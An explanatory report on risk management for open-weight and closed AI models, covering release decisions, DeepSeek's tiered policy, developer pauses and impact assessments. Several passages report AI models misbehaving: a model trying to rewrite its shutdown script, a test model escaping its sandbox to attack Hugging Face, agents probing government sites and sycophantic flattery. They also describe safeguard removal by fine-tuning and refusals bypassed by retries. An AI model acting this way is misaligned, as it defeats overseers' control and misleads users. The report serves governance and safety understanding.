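# Risk management and safety measures for open and closed AI systems

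## What separates open from closed AI systems?

Risk management for artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what harm an AI system could do, reducing it, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Organisations that build or use AI draw on much the same methods for every system. But whether the public can download the system's underlying model, or the company that made it keeps it on its own servers, heavily affects who can apply a method, whether somebody else can undo it, and whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards.

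### Weights and access

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it, sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Training takes a great deal of computing power, but anyone who has the finished weights can build on the result without repeating the training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats the weights as the component that matters most for governance. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of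 data to change its behaviour or skills.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests. The model runs on a server, and users receive only its answers. Whoever runs the server can therefore see every request, refuse some of them, and quickly replace the model with another. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them without sending any requests to the developer.

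Several arrangements fall between open and closed. Some developers offer hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads training examples and the developer trains the model and keeps the changed version on its own servers. Outsiders can still damage a model's safeguards to some extent this way, and several of the fine-tuning attacks cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) used such services. But the developer can inspect the uploaded examples and shut down the resulting model.

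Open-weight releases vary too. The research group Epoch AI, in its database of models, separates weights under a licence that restricts use, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, from weights without such restrictions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Fully open source goes further still, since the developer also publishes the training data and the code. Most releases that companies describe as open stop short of that, and Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch with the weights alone. (The law has its own definitions of openness, which a later section takes up.)

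A model can also move along this range. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, available through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot kept the promise, but in practice the model was closed for the twelve days in between.

### The people and the measures

The developer of a closed model is often also its hosting company, which runs the model for others on its own computers. Open weights allow different companies to fill these roles. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model. Few people own machines that could run a model of that size, so hosting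 companies remain important even when the weights are freely available.

People usually download models from a model-sharing site. The best known, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in a product or process, whether or not it trained the model. Examples are a bank with a customer-service assistant and a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes. The user is the person who types the question.

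All of these parties have some share in five kinds of measure.

- **Risk management**, in the narrower sense of a continuing process, means identifying risks, choosing which to reduce, and judging whether the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is tolerable.
- **Impact assessment** is a structured study of whom a system will affect, how, and what the organisation responsible will do about it.
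- **Evaluation** is testing: finding out what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold.
- **Technical safety measures** make harmful output less likely or harder to obtain, either through built-in safeguards, which lie in the weights and travel with them, or through external safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests, which run around the model.
- **Information sharing** means passing on documentation, discovered flaws and reports of incidents to people who can act on them.

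### What changes once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without external safeguards such as filters, which are separate programs. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran them on services other than the developers' own, so any monitoring on the developers' servers did not cover the tests. The only resistance came from the weights themselves, when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals with a few repeat attempts. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends releasing filters alongside the weights, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse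 and give deployers a ready-made safeguard to build into products.

Anyone can also modify an open-weight model, changing its weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers have tried training models to resist such changes, but AISI found that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could undo the methods then available within minutes. A company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards without noticing, and standard tests often miss the damage.

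The developer of a closed model can also take back a release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model that it ran in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Users did not have to do anything, or even know about the fault, because every copy in use was on servers that OpenAI controlled.

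That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues compare the two releases because OpenAI could reverse only the GPT-4o update. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have taken down the files and put up a corrected version. That would have slowed the spread of the old model and given people a reason to switch, but it would not have changed the copies people already had. Central control made the GPT-4o fault quick to spread as well as quick to fix, because OpenAI could change the model for ChatGPT's users with a single decision.

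Once copies of a model are in circulation, nobody can monitor their use centrally. The host of a closed model can ask customers who they are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes weights has no accounts to close for people who run their own copies, and can rely on little more than its licence. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used the models for military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence of how weak such terms are in practice. Research on how people use open models is also harder, because download counts measure how often a file was fetched and give almost no information about what people did with it.

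Finally, responsibility for an open model spreads along a longer supply chain. Epoch AI lists test results for Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, both under Moonshot's own name and as served by Fireworks, an American hosting company. Before the original weights become part of a finished product, somebody may also fine-tune the model and upload the new version, somebody else may compress it to run on cheaper machines, and a deployer in a third country may build an application on top. Any of them could introduce a fault or deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. If the product then harms someone, it can be hard to establish whose change was to blame. Closed models can have several contributors too, but one company usually coordinates them.

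### What openness gives to safety work

The same access that lets outsiders remove a model's safeguards also lets them study those safeguards. Outsiders examining a closed model generally work only from its inputs and outputs. This can be enough to find serious problems, and outside testing helped to expose GPT-4o's sycophancy. But researchers need special access from the developer to study what happens inside a closed model or how it behaves after being altered. The release of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model close to the best of early 2025, allowed independent researchers to do such work without asking permission. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its research.

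Deployers also benefit from open weights. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no data goes back to the provider. The provider also cannot alter or retire that copy, which matters to deployers who have tested a model carefully and need the results to remain valid. This stability follows from the irreversibility of open release. OpenAI's ability to replace GPT-4o overnight protected users in April 2025, but the same ability means that a deployer's tests of a hosted model can go out of date without warning.

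AISI also counts wider testing for flaws and a less concentrated market among the benefits of open weights. How far these benefits extend depends on what else the developer publishes. Without the training data, for example, researchers have to guess where a behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of managing these risks needs open methods and evaluations as much as open weights.

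### How close open models are to closed ones

This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

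In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares models on an index built from cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

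Most of the difference between the estimates of three months and six or seven months seems to come from which skill is measured. On Epoch AI's own all-round index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, which is close to Raschka's figure, so the choice of index cannot explain much. Kimi K3's results also vary by skill. By Raschka's method it was 95 days behind at launch, but in a joint British and American test of hacking ability it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two governments published the assessment as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

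Timing explains some of the rest. Epoch AI made its cyber comparison before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model used for the three-month figure. Developers' choices may also play a part. Maier describes how Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as a closed model from June 2026 at attacking three simulated networks, which suggests a cyber gap of four to five months when the weights came out.

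These figures depend on which tests and models are compared. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, but a laboratory may have reached the same level earlier with a model it has not released.

AISI sees the gap between closed and open systems as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The gap also affects the decision whether to release a model at all, because it bears on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

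The table sets out who can apply each kind of measure once a model is in use.

| Kind of measure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer, throughout the model's life, because it can restrict, change or withdraw the model; deployers for their own products | The developer mainly before release; afterwards each hosting company and deployer for the copy it runs |
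| Impact assessment | The developer, with evidence from use of its service; deployers for their own uses | The developer, largely by forecast; deployers for their own uses |
| Evaluation | The developer in full; outsiders through the API, or with whatever further access the developer grants | Anyone with the skill and the computing power, including on modified versions |
| Technical safety measures | The developer, both built-in and external; deployers can add filters of their own | The developer for built-in safeguards; whoever runs the model for external ones; anyone with a copy can try to remove either |
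| Information sharing | The developer, which holds the usage records and can contact its customers; deployers, users and researchers can report problems to it | The developer through published documentation; modifiers, sharing sites, hosts and deployers each for the part they can see |

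## How does a developer decide whether to release a model?

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone else has a copy. For a closed model, release is one of many decisions, but publishing a model's weights is close to final. Developers of open and closed models use much the same process to decide whether to release them, and they borrowed it from older industries.

### The risk management cycle

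The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000 guide (current edition 2018) sets out a process that any organisation can use for any kind of risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, applies similar ideas to AI and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both are voluntary, and a developer that followed either would go through roughly the same steps.

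The developer starts by writing down how the model could cause harm, to whom, and through whose actions. Specific scenarios are the most useful because testers can work out from them which skills to measure, which they can't do from a broad label like "cyber risk". For example, a criminal might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then to write code that locks the hospital's files. Testers can measure how well the model does each of these tasks.

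In the next step, analysis, the developer estimates how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be. The simplest method is to multiply the two. A fault with a one-in-ten chance each year of causing $1 million of damage has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and so does a fault with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion. Few companies would treat them alike, because a company can pay for the first and carry on, while the second could ruin it and many other people. The second estimate is also much less certain, because nobody has a record of such events to learn from. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected cost would be $10 million a year.

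The developer then compares the result with a threshold, ideally one it set before seeing the result. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can both follow its framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

A risk above the threshold needs treatment. The developer can avoid the risk by not releasing the model, reduce it with safeguards or narrower access, pass part of it to someone else through insurance or a contract, or knowingly accept it. The developer then repeats the analysis to estimate the residual risk. The type of release matters most at this step, because the estimate for a hosted model can include the developer's filters and account checks, while the estimate for open weights can include only protections that will still work when other people run the model on their own machines.

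Someone also needs the authority to block a release. ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk, and NIST's "govern" heading covers who approves a release, who can object and what records they keep. After release, the developer monitors the model and uses what it learns to reassess the risks. If it has published the weights, it can mostly apply those lessons only to its next model.

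### If this capability, then these safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for applying this cycle to severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these frameworks appeared after May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary industry commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the commitments encouraged companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities in advance and to plan what to do if a model crossed them.

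Most of the promises take an "if-then" form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards ready before taking the next step. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier to follow, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development as well, since it could do damage while still inside the company.

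With an if-then commitment, a developer does not have to predict when a capability will arrive, and it can decide how to respond before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it. The decision also depends on something a laboratory can test, such as whether a model can write a working exploit, rather than on the likelihood of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

However, risk depends on more than capability. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries to is less dangerous than one that does so readily. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek makes this distinction in its policy and also considers the resources a model can use and the setting in which it runs.

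### DeepSeek's policy for two channels

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer best known for its open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its Systemic Risk Management Policy on 3 December 2026. The company releases models through its own website and API and as downloadable weights, so the policy has to cover both. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open-weight distribution.

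DeepSeek's policy does not treat openness as a risk in itself. The company reaffirms that it will keep publishing weights, citing the usual benefits for research, outside scrutiny and local control of data. It adds that open weights give defenders tools they can adapt.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. DeepSeek uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The company includes behaviours such as self-replication, seeking power, and building or improving other AI systems without human direction (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

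In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can differ between the API and downloadable weights, so DeepSeek approves the two channels separately.

In a test the week before, Concordia AI, a safety organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Because those guardrails are not included with the weights, DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without them, which it calls a guardrail-free evaluation.

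DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets: the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and the world's leading models that developers offer only through controlled access, such as an API. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company makes this comparison separately for each domain and ignores overall rankings. A model with mediocre average scores can still be among the most dangerous in one field. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers for each domain.

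| Tier | The model's level in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis and three further conditions |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

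A red line is a level of risk that the company treats as intolerable, and a red-line analysis estimates how close a release would come to it. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also strictly apply its safeguards, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must complete the guardrail-free evaluation, consider a staged release, and get explicit approval from its AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. By default, DeepSeek will not publish the weights of an L3 model. It can make an exception only if the red-line analysis finds a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line.

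DeepSeek's written risk estimate has five parts, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). It covers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain those judgements are and why, what the release would add to existing risk (its marginal contribution), and what it would add in combination with everything else (its cumulative contribution). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. The company's options then include suspending the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

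DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may also invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

### An invented model under these rules

Suppose a developer that follows DeepSeek's rules has just finished a model named Heron. Suppose also that a single score out of 100 captures its ability in each domain, although in practice DeepSeek's experts would weigh many results. In chemistry and biology, Heron scores 55, below the strongest open-weight model at 62 and the best closed model at 80, so it is L1 in that domain. In cyber, it scores 70, above the strongest open-weight model at 64 but below the best closed model at 88, so it is L2. In manipulation and loss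 of control, it trails the strongest open-weight models, so it is L1 in both.

The developer looks at the hosted service first. With filters on incoming requests, Heron completes a simulated network attack in one of 20 attempts, and the developer can suspend any customer who keeps trying, so it approves the API.

To assess a release of the weights, testers switch off the filters, and Heron now succeeds in nine of 20 attempts. The cyber tier alone triggers the extra requirements, despite the L1 result in chemistry and biology, so the developer needs a red-line analysis. Suppose the red line is a model that would let an untrained person break into a power station's control systems. Heron can exploit known flaws in ordinary office networks but cannot navigate industrial equipment, so it is still short of the red line. How far short is a matter of judgement, because an attacker with better tools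 and six months to fine-tune the model might get further than the testers did in two weeks.

A better filter would do little to make the weights safer, so the developer then trains Heron to be worse at writing exploits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and repeats the guardrail-free test on the weakened version. It also considers giving the weights to selected security researchers first. Finally, the ethics committee approves the release, asks for more work or refuses. If the committee refuses, customers can still use Heron through the API.

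Suppose the committee refuses, and a month later a rival publishes an open-weight model with a cyber score of 75. Heron would then be L1 in cyber, although it has not changed, and the developer could publish it under the standard procedure.

There is a good argument for this result. An attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from Heron, so withholding it deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all the others. A second dangerous model can also add risk, for example if it runs on cheaper machines or is easier to fine-tune. DeepSeek's reviewers can raise this in the record of cumulative contribution, but it is less clear that a bad answer there would stop an L1 release.

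The upper boundary, L3, also rises when American companies offer stronger closed models, so DeepSeek can publish stronger models too. If those companies slowed down while DeepSeek kept going, its models would reach L3 sooner, and it would have to withhold weights it could otherwise have released.

### How other developers treat weights

Meta based its framework on fixed descriptions of harm rather than a comparison with rival models. The February 2025 version classified a model as high risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. Meta promised not to release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta promised to stop development. The word "uniquely" still requires a comparison, because a model cannot uniquely enable an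 attack that other available tools already make possible.

A company that commits to protecting a model's weights from theft has in practice ruled out publishing them. OpenAI's framework has no separate set of levels for open weights, but OpenAI promises strong protection against theft of the weights at the High level. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, likewise tied its 2025 capability thresholds to levels of security for the weights as well as to safeguards on use.

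Open release is therefore limited to models below the threshold. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell short of High. In addition to this absolute test, they compared the model with open-weight models already in circulation and found that it added little. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This has much the same effect as DeepSeek's moving boundary, except that OpenAI must announce the change.

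Amazon promised in its 2025 framework not to deploy a model that crossed a critical capability threshold without appropriate safeguards. It published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Much depends on what counts as "appropriate" for a model like Ergo, because only the safeguards inside the model are sure to remain after download. Under DeepSeek's rules, the decision would probably have been easy. On Raschka's general index, Ergo was about twelve weeks further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If the same were true in each risk domain, Ergo would be L1 in all of them.

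### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Even if a developer withholds a finished model, thieves can steal it, and a sufficiently capable model might cause harm during testing. Some developers have therefore also promised to stop training if their safeguards become inadequate for the model's capabilities.

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pausing if a model's capabilities outgrew the protections the company had ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Critics thought the company had dropped the promise just as it began to matter. That November, the organisers of a public statement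 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Developers did pause in 2026, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's slowdown in August. One was an incident in July, in which a safety test of its models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the incident as a model escaping its sandbox, the closed-off environment where developers test models, and reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

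*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller runs. It also extended a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

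OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the decision earlier, from the release of a finished model to the next stage of training.

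By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both describing pauses as part of their work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, OpenAI described its layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release, and stated that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested considering a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January to gain time for safeguards. On 1 December, both companies announced they would slow down to work on alignment and the security of their weights.

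Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, it delayed a model, so a company can evidently stop without a commitment. A commitment matters more when the company would prefer to continue, and a voluntary delay does not assure outsiders that it would stop in that case. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence that frameworks influence decisions, because one of the two reasons OpenAI gave was a threshold it had written down in advance. But OpenAI had also just had a serious incident and might have paused anyway.

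If the leading closed developers pause, others can catch up, and the pause has no effect on open weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged that pausing can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage when it called for shared rules, under which each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed an agreed limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

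### Numbers, judgement and outside checks

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. The AI frameworks contain hardly anything comparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it does not state how unlikely such harm must be for a release to be acceptable. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement and does not specify in its policy how large the safety margin for an L3 model has to be.

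Developers have reasonable grounds for not basing release decisions on precise risk estimates or fixed pass marks. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar parts, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and the people trying to misuse it will change their methods. A precise probability of harm might therefore mean very little, even if it looks rigorous. Fixed pass marks become less useful over time because the tests become too easy or developers start training towards them. OpenAI treats the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as something to work towards, and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment also sees a benefit in voluntary commitments, which give companies a flexible way to become more open about their safeguards and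 could grow into an informal international consensus.

Still, this flexibility leaves much to the judgment of the developer's own staff. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of the teams that manage its release, which should make it harder to hide an unfavorable result. However, the ethics committee includes people from the model and product teams, who may well want the model released. Outside experts join the committee only by invitation.

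DeepSeek promises that the model card it publishes with each general-purpose model will confirm that it has carried out the assessment, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. But, as ChinaTechNews points out, it does not commit to publishing the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, so readers may learn that DeepSeek found a margin without being able to check whether it was wide enough. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a biological attack could help an attacker. DeepSeek could show the full analysis to an independent reviewer bound to keep it confidential. It has already let Concordia AI test a model, though as a commissioned evaluator without the power to stop a release.

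OpenAI faced the same problem in August, when some online commenters asked what evidence would let outsiders verify that its safety work was complete, and others suspected that a "safety pause" could be a cover for a training run that had gone badly. Neither group could find out. With hosted models, regulators or customers can at least press for answers while the developer can still act on them. With open weights, an outside check is most useful in the days before publication, when usually only employees of the company that wants to publish have the full evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for some independent evaluation, but the frameworks mostly leave the final decision to the developer.

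## How is impact assessed when uses are unknown?

A model can be in DeepSeek's lowest risk tier in every domain and still be a poor choice for deciding who gets a loan. Frontier safety frameworks deal with severe harm, such as a biological attack. They do not cover whether a bank's software marks people down for clumsy writing or how those people can get the decision corrected, which are questions for an impact assessment.

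Researchers often divide the work in the same way. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and is meant to complement assessments of human rights, fairness and privacy. The previous edition also covered bias, copyright and environmental effects.

The more someone knows about a use, the better they can predict these everyday effects. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists coding assistants, chatbots and document-search systems among the intended uses. These are classes of use, and the developer can test for faults that would matter across a whole class, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

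Suppose a bank plans to put 400 loan applications a week through a system built on Inkling. In a trial on the bank's own past cases, the system wrongly marks down 2 per cent of applicants. The bank can expect to treat about 400 people a year unfairly, and it can check what the wrongly marked applicants in the trial have in common. Thinking Machines could not make this calculation, because it does not know how many people apply, who they are, or whether a loan officer checks the scores. The developer of a closed model can learn more once customers start sending requests, but it rarely sees what a customer does with an answer.

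### A deployer's assessment, step by step

The bank could organise its work around ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary standard that ISO (2025) published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard begins with triage, a short assessment that shows whether the system needs a full one. A system that affects people's access to credit clearly needs the full assessment.

The bank then sets the scope of the assessment. The final draft of the ISO standard allows an organisation to assess a whole system or a single component. The bank chooses the whole system, including the screen that shows the loan officer the score, because even a fairly accurate model can do damage if staff accept every score without reading the file. The bank also decides who is responsible for the assessment and who else should contribute, such as lawyers, security staff and labour representatives.

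Next, the bank sets its thresholds by deciding which uses are sensitive, meaning they could seriously harm people, and which are restricted by law, contract or its own policy. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the standard, an organisation should also record what happens when a use crosses a threshold, for example who has to review it.

The bank can now describe the system, its data, the places and languages where it will operate, and the people it will affect. It estimates the size and likelihood of each benefit and harm, including harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's draft defines this as unintended use that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. An example would be a loan officer who stops reading the files after the model gives sensible scores for a month. The definition is a poor fit for a criminal who downloads the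 same model and strips out its safeguards, so the assessment cannot replace the severe-risk tests.

The European Union's AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things the assessment must contain, and the table applies them to the invented bank.

| What Article 27 requires | What the bank might write |
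|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The system scores applications for loans of up to €10,000, and a loan officer makes the decision |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Two years from January 2028, about 400 applications a week |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially recent immigrants and people with short credit histories |
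| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusal, and lower scores for people who make mistakes in written English |
| Human oversight | A loan officer reads the full file before any refusal and can overrule the score |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Suspend the scoring, reopen the affected cases and answer complaints within 14 days |

The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but does not apply to safety components in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.

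The bank must send the results of the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act's rules on products. It must also update the assessment when one of the six elements changes. Recital 96 of the Act suggests, but does not require, that deployers involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A bank could therefore complete the assessment without consulting any of the people it might refuse.

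Several organisations have tried to make fundamental rights impact assessments more useful. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the process in five phases. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, combines a questionnaire with a matrix and applies them to a test case called LoanLens. Several of the team work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has called for clear and consistent official guidance.

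Article 27 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented bank's system had gone into service in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the bank might not have needed an assessment.

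The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment that many must already carry out. This saves work, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could become a shortcut that narrows the impact assessment to data protection. For example, the bank might establish that it handles applicants' records lawfully and securely, but give little thought to how a wrongful refusal affects a family.

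### What the deployer needs from the developer

To assess the risks properly, the bank needs to know which version of the model it will use, how the developer tested it, where it tends to fail and what data it learned from. The bank may get some of this information indirectly, because the firm that sells the loan system may have built it on another company's model. The AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

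With a closed model, such an agreement can be part of the contract the customer already signs. The customer can ask for confidential test results and try the model on its own cases through the API. It should also ask for advance notice of changes. ISO recommends that an organisation repeat its assessment before it makes a significant change, but a customer cannot do that if the developer replaces a hosted model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

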